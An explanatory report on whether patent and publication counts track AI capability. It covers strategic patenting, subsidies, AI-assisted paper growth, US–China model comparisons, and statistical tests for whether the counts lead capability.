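Companies usually settle patent conflicts with a cross-licence, in which each lets the other use its patents. The company with the weaker collection often pays the difference, so both have a reason to collect patents they may never use. A large collection also deters lawsuits, since anyone who sues its owner can expect to be sued in return. In another form of strategic patenting, some companies patent alternatives to their own products that they don't intend to make, so that rivals can't make them.

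Strategic patenting can raise patent counts without any new inventions. For example, two chip makers with 100 patents each might exchange licences and agree that the one with fewer patents will pay the other $50,000 for each patent it is short. One then spends $2 million to file 100 more patents on old ideas, expecting to collect $5 million a year later. If the other does the same, neither owes anything, and the number of patents has doubled at a cost of $2 million to each company.

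### Why chip makers patented more

In surveys in 1983 and 1994, research managers in the American semiconductor industry rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention. Yet the industry's patents per million dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, doubled from about 0.3 in 1982 to 0.6 in 1992, while the figure for manufacturing as a whole hardly changed.

Hall and Ziedonis (*The patent paradox revisited*, 2001) studied 95 of these firms from 1979 to 1995 and interviewed managers at seven. The managers all said the law had changed their incentives. In 1982 Congress created the Federal Circuit appeals court, which made patents easier to enforce. A few years later Polaroid's patent suit forced Kodak out of the instant camera business, and Texas Instruments won cases that let it charge other chip makers more. Chip makers had a lot to lose if a court shut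 them down, because a factory that cost about $100 million in the early 1980s cost over $1 billion by the mid-1990s.

Companies "harvested" patents from work they had already done. One manufacturer raised its yearly applications from about 100 in 1993 to over 650 in 1996 on a fairly stable research budget, and was aiming for 1,000. One manager said many patentable inventions had been "sitting around". Because individual patents are hard to value, some negotiators just compared how many each side had, which gave companies a reason to patent even trivial ideas.

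Hall and Ziedonis also estimated what predicted the patent counts of 34 established firms before and after the change, holding company size constant:

| A 10 percent rise in | 1979–1983 | 1989–1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending per employee | 4.5% more patents | 0.4% more patents |
| Plant and equipment per employee | No clear effect | 5.6% more patents |

By the early 1990s, a firm's factories were a better guide to its patent count than its research budget was. This weakens the case for using patent counts to measure research effort, which is their best-supported use. Research effort still matters for comparing large firms with small ones, but a change in the law can weaken the link between spending and patents within a few years.

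The economists Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner had studied the overall surge in American patenting and concluded that companies had become better at managing research. Hall and Ziedonis found better management in the chip industry too, but mainly in how firms handled patents. Some of the growth came from a real change in the industry. Companies that designed chips without making them became common after 1982, and the new ones patented about five times as much as other firms of similar size and spending, partly because they needed patents to attract investors. The study leaves out IBM, Motorola and all foreign chip makers because their published accounts don't separate chip research from their other research.

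AI may be at the start of a similar episode. In December 2025 the US patent office told its examiners to treat improvements to AI models more favourably. If companies respond by filing applications for old work, the number of published AI applications will start to rise around the middle of 2027, because applications are usually published 18 months after filing. A forecaster unaware of the policy change could mistake the rise for an increase in invention.

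### Software patents from companies that sell hardware

Between 1981 and 1994, courts made software, a field close to AI, much easier to patent. *An Empirical Look at Software Patents* (Bessen and Hunt, 2004) used a keyword search to find 130,650 software patents granted from 1976 to 1999. Successful applications nearly quadrupled from 1987 to 1996 (16 percent a year), while industrial research spending rose by about half (4.4 percent a year) and the number of programmers grew by 7.1 percent a year.

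Manufacturers had 75 percent of the software patents in the sample but employed 11 percent of the country's programmers and systems analysts, while software publishers had 5 percent of the patents. After allowing for research spending, programmers and other factors, Bessen and Hunt found that improved productivity could explain less than half of the increase. The companies with the most patents were in computers, electrical equipment and instruments, where strategic patenting was already common.

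Companies that moved further into software patents tended to spend less on research, relative to their sales, than other companies did. We would expect the opposite if patents encouraged research. Bessen and Hunt suggest that a patent arms race may have diverted money from research, but they say their data cannot identify the cause. Critics objected that the keyword search used to find software patents misclassified some of them. Bessen and Hunt estimated that 16 percent of the patents they flagged were not about software, and they got broadly similar results with a different definition.

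### How one company changed Japan's numbers

SoftBank is the largest owner of generative AI patents. Its 2023 filings became public in 2025. WIPO counts 2,985 patent families in SoftBank's name, about 85 times the number of patent filings held by OpenAI. SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest investors.

SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, said at the shareholders' meeting in June 2023 that he had come up with over 600 inventions since the previous October. Shin (2023), in *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears*, reports that Son gave ChatGPT an idea, took its criticism and repeated the exchange, sometimes several dozen times, until it praised the idea as feasible. Staff were on call around the clock to receive the results. Son (2023), in *CEO Message*, put the total at about 630 in eight months. He wrote that many ideas came to him in his sleep and that most of them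 would "turn out to be duds". According to TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises*, he set up five offices to file the patents. SoftBank also held a contest for its employees, who sent in about 52,000 ideas for using generative AI in ten days.

The dates fit, but nobody has published a breakdown that connects these ideas with the 2,985 families. Son's 630 ideas would account for about a fifth of the families if each became one. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to have helped with the earliest. WIPO links the filings to SoftBank's broader move into AI, which includes data centres and a Japanese language model.

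The Japanese patent office charges only 14,000 yen for an application, about $100 at 2023 exchange rates, and the applicant has three years to decide whether to pay the much larger examination fee. If each family began as one Japanese application, SoftBank became the world's largest owner of generative AI patent families for about $300,000 in filing fees, plus the cost of drafting. WIPO's count doesn't depend on grants, so examiners may not have read any of the applications.

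The effect on national figures was enormous. Japanese inventors had 398 generative AI families published in 2023 and 3,835 in 2025. Without SoftBank, the 2025 figure would have been about 860:

3,835 − 2,978 = 857

Without SoftBank, Japan's total would have roughly doubled in two years, while the world total rose about 2.7-fold. SoftBank also accounts for about a sixth of the worldwide increase between 2024 and 2025. When a patent series jumps suddenly, it should be recalculated without the largest applicant. If most of the jump disappears, it reflects one company's decision and is weak evidence about a country or a technology.

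### Targets and subsidies in China

In China, the government wanted higher patent counts. Shanghai began paying part of applicants' patent fees in 1999, and by 2007 nearly every province had a similar programme. Some local governments paid more than a patent cost to obtain. Companies could also use patents to qualify as "high-tech enterprises", which pay 15 percent corporate income tax instead of 25. National five-year plans set targets for invention patents, the most thoroughly examined kind, of 3.3 per 10,000 people for 2015 and 12 for 2020.

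Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent Statistics: A Good Indicator for Innovation in China?*, matched patents to large and medium-sized Chinese companies. They found that patent counts rose with research spending and sales, as they do elsewhere, but that subsidies had raised the counts by more than 30 percent. Subsidised applicants also tended to claim narrower inventions, which pass examination more easily. Hu, Zhang and Zhao (2017), in *China as Number One?*, found that the link between companies' patents and their research spending and productivity weakened during the surge in patenting after 2007. They concluded that motives other than innovation had probably played a large part in the surge.

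The Chinese government came to a similar view. In January 2021 the patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by June and to phase out payments for granted patents before 2025. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 replaced the old target with one for "high-value" invention patents, which include those kept for over ten years or also obtained abroad.

The number of utility models, a weaker type of patent that needs no full examination, fell by about a third between 2021 and 2023, while the number of invention patents kept growing. This suggests that subsidies had mostly paid for the cheapest kind of patent, though stricter checks by the patent office may also have contributed to the fall. Analysts of AI patents usually count only invention patents, so the worst of the inflation probably doesn't affect their totals.

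To see how much the rest might matter, suppose that subsidies inflated China's AI patents by 30 percent, the figure from the older study. Fang and colleagues count 183,302 Chinese AI patents granted in 2023 and 48,197 American ones. Removing the inflation gives:

183,302 / 1.3 ≈ 141,000

China would still have nearly three times as many. A general subsidy raises patents of every kind, so it also can't easily explain why AI patents grew from 3 percent of Chinese patents in 2014 to about 20 percent in 2023. An incentive that favours AI could explain that growth. The "high-value" category includes invention patents in "strategic emerging industries", which cover AI, so local officials who need to meet the target now have a reason to encourage AI patents in particular.

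### What share prices say about Chinese patents

SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More*, a brief from Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy, summarises a study by Fang and colleagues that used share prices to value patents. In both China and the United States, AI patents were worth more than other patents, which is evidence against the claim that subsidies filled China's AI totals with worthless patents. The premium was largest in machine learning and language processing and smaller in hardware.

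If Chinese companies had been padding their portfolios mainly with AI patents, we would expect investors to value those patents less than the others. Investors did not, which is evidence against the most dismissive view.

But the premium compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents, whose numbers subsidies had also inflated. AI patents could be better than the rest and still be mostly poor. An average can also hide many worthless patents. Suppose a company has 100 AI patents, of which five are worth $1 million each and 95 are worth nothing, and its other patents are worth $20,000 each. The average AI patent is worth $50,000, a premium of 150 percent, although 95 percent are worthless. The share-price method could not identify those 95, because researchers who use it divide the change in a company's value equally among patents it receives on the same day.

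SCCEI extends the premium to universities, but Fang and colleagues note that share prices can be used to value only listed companies' patents. This limit matters in China, where universities hold many AI patents. SCCEI's evidence for universities is that private Chinese firms are somewhat more likely to cite patents from universities and state-owned companies (a score of 0.533) than from other private firms (0.467). It treats these citations as the firms' voluntary choice, but examiners may have added some, and the gap is small.

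Investors were also excited about AI in these years, and a patent can raise a company's share price by persuading them that the company is serious about AI, even if the invention is ordinary. The premium is therefore a reason not to dismiss Chinese AI patents, but it does not measure how well any AI system performs.

### Rewards for papers

Researchers also change how they publish when their papers are counted. Chinese universities used to pay cash for papers in international journals. *Publish or Impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) collected the policies of 100 universities and found rewards of up to $165,000 for one paper. In 2016 the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was almost $44,000, several times a professor's yearly salary. In 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop paying for papers.

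How much such rewards reduce quality is less clear. Australia began distributing some university funding by the number of publications in the 1990s. Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's Increased Share of ISI Publications*, found that output rose fastest in the least influential journals, and her study became the standard warning against paying for volume. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse Effects of Output-Based Research Funding?*, re-examined the Australian case and concluded that the influence of Australian papers had improved. In both studies, the number of papers rose after the funding rule changed, which is a problem for anyone using that number as an indicator, whatever happened to quality.

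### AI tools and the number of papers

Language models can raise publication counts by reducing the time researchers spend writing. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Usage in Scientific Papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked words that language models use unusually often and estimated that AI had written or changed about 22 percent of the text in computer science abstracts by September 2024.

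Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, used a similar method to study whether language models make researchers more productive. Using about two million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024, they identified when each author seemed to start using a language model and compared that author's later output with that of similar authors who had not started. Users posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on two other servers, one for biology and one for the social sciences. The gains were largest for researchers at Asian institutions, who probably benefited most from help with English.

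The extra papers were also harder to judge. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex language were more likely to be published later in a journal or at a conference, while the reverse was true of papers that seemed to use AI. Editors and readers had used polished writing as a rough sign of care, but language models can polish a weak paper as easily as a strong one.

Researchers chose whether to use AI, so part of the gain may have another cause. Someone with three unfinished papers and a deadline, for example, has more reason to try ChatGPT. The method also misses people who edit the AI's text well. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found a much larger gap. Scientists who used AI methods in their research published three times as many papers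 as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Well-funded laboratories are more likely to use AI tools, so the tools alone are unlikely to have tripled output. The study also found that research with AI covered a narrower range of topics.

Some of the growth in papers comes from formulaic studies. In *Explosion of Formulaic Research Articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that link a single factor to a single illness using one American health survey. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The survey had been freely available for many years, so its availability can't explain the sudden growth. The researchers suspect AI tools and companies that sell ready-made papers, though they could not prove it for individual papers.

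### arXiv and STOC introduce limits

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and explained that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions still rose in the first month of the cap, to 42,152, then a record.

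Submissions might have risen more without the cap, since October is usually a busy month on arXiv. But the cap applies to the person who uploads a paper, so a team with six papers can divide them among three members. Most researchers also write far fewer than two papers a month and would never reach the limit.

The earlier estimate gives a sense of how much of the doubling AI tools could explain. If every arXiv author had started using a language model during those two years and had become a third more productive, submissions would have grown by a third. Another 50 percent on top of that would be needed to double them:

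2 / 1.33 ≈ 1.5

The remainder must come from new authors, ordinary growth, or tools that have become much more useful since mid-2024. It is probably a mixture, and we can't tell from the total alone how much each contributed.

Theoretical computer science has changed faster. STOC, one of its two leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. In November 2026 the public list for the 2027 conference showed 1,665. The programme committee had already introduced experimental rules because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* sets out these rules. An author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

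The committee's concern was about understanding, and many of the additional papers may well be correct, which makes STOC a different case from the health survey papers. In this field a paper usually consists of a theorem and its proof, and AI systems have become good at finding proofs. Some of the extra submissions are therefore real results that nobody would have had time to prove before, while others are probably small results that nobody would have bothered to write up. A count gives both the same weight, and a hiring committee may do the same. *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes a proposal by theory faculty that hiring committees consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones.

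### The record for patent applications

Patent applications worldwide grew 6 percent in 2025 to a record 3.9 million, the fastest growth in nearly a decade, according to WIPO figures in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). Applicants from China filed 1.9 million of them, after the subsidies were due to end.

There is good reason to expect AI-written applications to raise the number of patent filings, though they may not explain the record. In Moser's model from the previous section, an inventor applies for a patent when it would add more to her profit than it costs. Suppose a patent on a minor idea would add $6,000. If drafting and filing cost $10,000, she doesn't apply, but if AI brings the cost down to $4,000, she does. The extra applications will mostly cover ideas that were not worth patenting before, so the total rises while the average value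 falls.

The 2025 figures don't show whether AI-assisted writing has raised the number of applications on a large scale. WIPO does not report how many applications AI helped to write, and applicants have no reason to say, since US law allows only human inventors. There are also other explanations for the increase. Applications from India rose by 37.5 percent to 105,163, about 13 percent of the worldwide increase. Indian universities have paid a fifth of the normal fees since 2021, and their national ranking gives points for patents. The world total also covers all technologies, and computer technology made up 13 percent of the applications published in 2024.

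An early sign of AI drafting would be a rise in applications per inventor in many unrelated fields at once, with no matching rise in research spending. Grants should be less affected, because an examiner still has to decide that each invention is new. But grants come years later, and examiners with many more applications to read may take longer or check less carefully.

### When capability drives the count

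In the chip industry, patent counts rose for reasons that had nothing to do with the technology. AI tools create a different problem, because they connect the count to capability in the wrong direction:

papers = authors × papers per author

Better AI systems raise the second term. When a more capable model comes out, researchers learn to use it and post more papers over the following months. In this case, the count rises because capability has already risen, which makes it a lagging indicator.

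If new models keep coming, each surge in papers also comes just before the next model. An analyst could then mistake the count for a leading indicator, as with the lagging series that began rising before recessions.

The extra papers could still help produce the next model if AI systems find useful training methods and researchers publish them. The papers would then be both an effect and a cause of AI capability, and publication counts can't separate the two.

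Comparing fields can help separate the effects. If AI papers double while papers in economics and biology grow by 10 percent, the cause is probably specific to AI research, such as more money or more people. If all three grow at about the same rate, a shared cause is more likely, most obviously writing tools. The comparison is imperfect because AI researchers probably adopt new tools first. Counting the people who publish at least one AI paper a year, instead of the papers, removes most of the increase in output per author, although AI also makes it easier for newcomers to write their first paper.

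## Do the countries and firms with the most patents and papers have the best AI?

China has far more AI patents than any other country, even after correcting for subsidies. Stanford HAI credits China with 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States with 12.1 percent. Chinese models are very good, but the best ones are American, so patent totals don't track capability.

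| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Forward citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |
| Best score on Arena, March 2026 | 1,464 | 1,503 |

China leads on the measures that count every document, but its lead shrinks or disappears on the more selective ones. Many papers have no known country, so the paper shares are too low for both countries. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores like chess ratings.

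The countries with the most notable AI models also tend to rank high in patent counts. China and the United States have the most of both. South Korea, third in notable models with five, has 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people, about twice as many as China. But Luxembourg ranks second in AI patents per person and has no model on the 2025 list of notable models. In the data from *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025), the Cayman Islands rank above Israel, with 1,753 AI patents from 2010 to 2023, because companies register there for tax reasons and the data assign each patent to the country where its owner is registered.

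### How far ahead is the United States?

The Arena gap in March 2026 was 39 points, which Stanford HAI reports as 2.7 percent. That percentage has little meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the models would be exactly as far apart as before, but the gap would be 1.6 percent. A win rate is easier to interpret:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time, which is a small advantage.

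Later estimates vary a lot, mostly because they use different tests. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure is probably the better one because it fixed its tests in advance and included some that are not public, though a US agency isn't a neutral judge. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

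Over the summer, the gap between US and Chinese AI seemed to close. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in Arena's test of front-end coding, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record, although the Arena gap had been 0.4 percent in February 2025.

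By December the American lead over China looked much larger. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reports these figures in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Artificial Analysis had revised the index in late October, adding harder tasks and more private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer because it tests long, difficult work instead of factual knowledge.

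Plotted on one chart, these figures would show the gap falling from 9 percent to 3 and then jumping to 28, but much of that movement would come from changing the test. The estimates in months are steadier. Those from CAISI and DeepSeek range from three to eight months. A British government institute put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, although that estimate covers only hacking skills. By these estimates, the United States is less than a year ahead, while China receives about six times as many AI patents.

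### Who cites whose patents

The United States looks much stronger when we count citations. Santarlasci and colleagues report that from 2010 to 2023, American AI patents received 1,147,971 forward citations, or about 14 per patent, while Chinese AI patents received 651,202, or about 3 per patent.

Some of this difference comes from the younger age of China's patents, and some from home bias, the tendency to cite patents from one's own country. Of the citations that Chinese patents received, 91 percent came from other Chinese patents, while the figure for American patents was 66 percent. To remove this home bias, we can look only at citations from Japan, the European Union and South Korea:

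United States: 51,807 + 55,021 + 37,923 = 144,751

China: 6,519 + 4,921 + 5,781 = 17,221

Outsiders cited American AI patents more than eight times as often as Chinese ones, even though China had almost three times as many. This is better evidence of American influence than the overall share, but it isn't conclusive. A German or Korean examiner can probably search English documents more easily than Chinese ones, and many of the Chinese patents were too new to have been cited by 2023.

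Chinese patents cited American ones 137,950 times, while American patents cited Chinese ones 26,331 times. Stanford HAI describes the flow in the opposite direction, with American patents often citing Chinese ones, but the totals in *Owning the Intelligence* rule out that reading. Its table contains about 634,000 citations to Chinese patents, which fits the overall figure of 651,202. Reading the table the other way gives about 810,000, more than the overall figure.

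Another way to pick out the important patents is to count only inventions that their owners protect in several countries, about 9 percent of the generative AI patent families published in 2025. WIPO notes that Chinese applicants file mostly at home, but it doesn't divide the 9 percent by country. About 76 of every 100 families published in 2024 and 2025 came from China. If 4 percent of those were international (an invented figure, for illustration), China would have about three of the nine international families in every 100, and its share would fall from about three-quarters to one-third.

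International filing also depends on where a company sells. A Chinese power company with no foreign customers has little reason to file in Europe, however good its invention is. The measure therefore probably overcorrects for low-value domestic patents, and China's true position probably lies between the two shares.

AI's share of a country's patents is a poor guide to its AI capability, even if it helps cancel out general subsidies, because a country with few patents of any kind can easily score high. Santarlasci and colleagues find that AI makes up 9 percent of American patents but only 2 percent of Chinese ones. By the same measure, Ireland is as specialised in AI as the United States.

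### Comparing companies

Companies offer a more direct test than countries, since it is companies that build most of the leading models. Eight organisations appear both in WIPO's figures for generative AI patents and in Stanford HAI's list of organisations with notable models in 2025. We can rank them on each measure and see how well the two rankings agree:

| Organisation | Patent families, 2014–2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Patent rank | Model rank | Difference squared |
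|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 1,902 | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 42.25 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1,083 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 805 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ByteDance | 789 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Tsinghua University | 660 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 497 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ant Group | 353 | 1 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 49 |

Baidu and Ant tie for seventh place in models, so each gets 7.5. The squared differences add up to 93.5. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n organisations and rank differences d, it is:

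1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 93.5 / (8 × 63) ≈ −0.1

Among these eight, then, the number of patents tells us almost nothing about the number of notable models.

However, eight companies are too few to settle the question. Without OpenAI, which relies mainly on secrecy and speed, the correlation is about 0.3. Without both OpenAI and Baidu, it is 0.94, which is nearly perfect. Even if the two rankings were unrelated in general, about one in twenty samples of this size would show a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, by chance. With so few companies, we also can't rule out a moderate positive relationship. But it would be wrong to drop OpenAI as an exception, because it made more notable models than anyone else, and a measure that works only without the leading company can't be used to identify it.

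The choice of organisations also makes patent counts look more predictive. Apart from OpenAI, all of them come from WIPO's list of the 25 largest owners of generative AI patents, the last of which has 349 patent families. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not on that list, so they must have fewer than 349 each. They made seven, five and four notable models in 2025, and adding them lowers the correlation to between about −0.1 and −0.3, depending on how many patents they have. Anthropic and xAI also had the two highest company scores on Arena in March 2026.

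Of the ten largest patent owners, only Alphabet and Baidu appear among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for notable models. The other eight include SoftBank, the insurer Ping An and China's State Grid, which runs power lines. A company like State Grid may use AI very well, but its patents reflect its use of AI rather than an ability to develop notable models.

Older patent rankings also matched the 2025 list of model makers poorly. IBM received 9,138 AI patents between 2010 and 2023, nearly three times as many as Google, but it isn't on the list. Baidu and Tencent passed IBM and Google in yearly AI patents in 2023, but in 2025 Baidu had one notable model, Tencent wasn't on the list, and Google had 12.

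Highly cited papers are a somewhat better guide than patents to which companies have the best AI. Google tied with Stanford University for the most papers among the 100 most cited from 2024. But OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are all missing from the 15 organisations Stanford HAI charts.

The country with the most patents may not have the best AI, because a patent total adds up the work of everyone in a country, while AI capability depends on the best system that anyone there has built. For example, a country with 50 good laboratories holding 200 patents each would have 10,000 patents, but a country with three excellent laboratories holding 100 each would have the better model with only 300.

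Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, broadly contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese laboratories. The 2025 list supports a milder version. It includes ten organisations from mainland China and eight from the United States, but OpenAI and Google made well over half of the American models. If patent and publication counts measure how many capable teams a country has, they could help predict how quickly others will copy an advance.

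### The best case for the counts

China passed the United States in AI patents and papers years before its models came close to American models in capability. Someone relying on those counts around 2020 would have expected China to become a serious competitor, and it did.

China probably passed the United States in AI patents between 2017 and 2020. The American share of AI patent grants peaked at 42.8 percent in 2015, when China's was probably still around 20 percent. If both shares had moved in straight lines to their 2024 values, they would have crossed in about 2017. But Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, sorted applications by filing year and the applicant's country, and found the United States still slightly ahead in 2018. By the time China took the lead in patents, it had already passed the United States in the number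 of AI journal papers. Stanford HAI's 2021 report found that China also took the lead in citations to journal papers in 2020.

According to Stanford HAI's 2025 report, the best American model at the end of 2023 was 17.5 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 31.6 points ahead on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A year later the gaps were 0.3 and 3.7 points. They narrowed partly because the American models were near the top of both tests and had little room to improve. But in February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was within five points of the best American model on Arena, which has no maximum score. The counts therefore preceded the catch-up by roughly five to eight years. The German broadcaster DW describes China as having gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind.

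This is the best evidence that the counts can lead capability, but it is only one event, and the middle of the period doesn't fit the pattern. China already led in patents and papers when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, yet American models were then far ahead for at least a year. Predicting the next big advance from patent counts would have given the wrong country.

Japan had a large share of the world's AI patents in the 1980s, before the United States overtook it. From 2010 to 2023 it received 36,436 AI patents, more than twice as many as the European Union. Yet Japan is not among the seven countries and territories that Stanford HAI lists for notable models in 2025. China caught up after building a large stock of patents but Japan did not, so something other than patents must explain the difference.

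### What else could explain China's catch-up?

Skilled researchers may be one reason China closed the gap in AI capability. China trained a great many of them, and its universities file large numbers of patents. If those researchers closed the gap, patent and paper counts had some value as an indicator, because they partly measure how many researchers a country has.

The most selective paper measure, however, seems to rise alongside AI capability rather than ahead of it. China had 33 of the 100 most-cited papers from 2021, 34 from 2022, 34 from 2023 and 41 from 2024, the year its models caught up. The measure may even lag, since researchers everywhere cite the papers behind a strong model once they start using it.

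Migration data are inconclusive. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. But the dataset covers only talent outside China, so it can't show how many Chinese researchers stayed at home or returned.

Chinese companies could also learn from American models. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and developers can use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this with American models. Some of the patents and papers in a count may therefore describe how to gain capability from other developers' models.

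Borrowing from other developers fits the speed of China's catch-up better than patent and publication counts do. China had been accumulating patents for a decade, but the benchmark gaps closed in about a year, soon after strong open-weight models became available. Borrowing can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek published methods of its own that American researchers then copied.

Computing power explains the catch-up poorly. American companies had more of it throughout and spent far more. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, although Lynch notes that this leaves out large Chinese state funds. On those figures alone, we would have expected the gap to widen. Computing power better explains why the United States has stayed ahead.

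New American restrictions may help to separate these explanations. The US government has tightened its limits on chips, and American companies are trying to block distillation of their models. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If China's models fall further behind while its patents and papers keep growing, then distillation and chips mattered more than the research that the counts measure. If Chinese companies keep pace anyway, the case for using the counts as indicators of AI capability becomes stronger.

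The wide gap in December's index fits the first outcome, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests only weeks earlier. A fair check would require scoring new models from both countries on the same version of the index for at least a year.

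## Did the counts rise before past jumps in AI capability?

China's catch-up is a single event, so any lead the counts had there may be luck. AI has had other jumps since the 1980s, and the question for each is whether the counts sped up before or after the best systems improved.

### How to test for a lead

The obvious method is to shift one yearly series forwards or backwards against the other and find the shift at which they match best. If paper counts match the next year's benchmark scores better than the same year's, paper counts seem to lead benchmark scores by a year.

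Total counts can hardly show whether publications rose before capability did. If papers grew by exactly 10 percent a year and an index of capability by exactly 30 percent, both would be straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and they would stay straight if shifted by five years. The correlation between their logarithms would be exactly 1 at every shift, so the data would support a five-year lead and a five-year lag equally well.

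All the information about timing is in the bumps. Suppose that over eight years capability grows by 10 percent a year, except for a jump of 40 percent in year 4. Papers also grow by 10 percent a year, but their 40 percent jump comes in year 5, when researchers rush into the field. Papers plainly follow by a year. The correlations are:

| Comparison | Totals (in logarithms) | Growth rates |
|---|---|---|
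| Papers with next year's capability (papers lead) | 0.93 | −0.17 |
| Papers with the same year's capability | 0.97 | −0.14 |
| Papers with last year's capability (papers lag) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing totals gives a correlation of 0.93 for the false hypothesis that paper counts rise before AI capability does, which many readers would take as strong support. When growth rates are compared instead, only the correlation for the correct hypothesis stands out.

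Granger's test, which economists also used on companies' patents and research budgets, is stricter. For papers and capability, the equation is:

capability growth this year = a + b × (capability growth last year) + c × (paper growth last year) + error

If c is statistically indistinguishable from zero, paper counts add no detectable information beyond the record of past capability. The analyst then swaps the two series to test whether capability helps to forecast papers. A series can pass the test without causing what it forecasts. For example, airlines sell more tickets to a city in the months before it hosts the Olympic Games, so ticket sales would help to forecast the Games.

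AI has too little history for this test to work well. Yearly data from 2012 to 2025 give only 13 growth rates. If the equation uses the two previous years of each series, that leaves 11 usable years to estimate five numbers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* warns that even several decades of yearly figures are a small sample, since each year closely resembles the one before.

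Running many tests makes false leads likely. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) ran 12 Granger tests on the shares of AI papers held by China, the United States, the European Union and India. Two gave a result that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. But with 12 independent tests and no real relationships, the chance of at least one such result is 46 percent:

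1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

The usual correction divides the 5 percent threshold by 12, and neither result survives it.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) takes the last step, Moore's check on new data, for research topics. It uses 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Its rule flags a topic that is new, has recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, appears at three or more of the conferences and still has at most 300 papers a year. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds on data up to 2021, applied the rule to 223 topics as of 2022 and then checked which had at least tripled by 2025.

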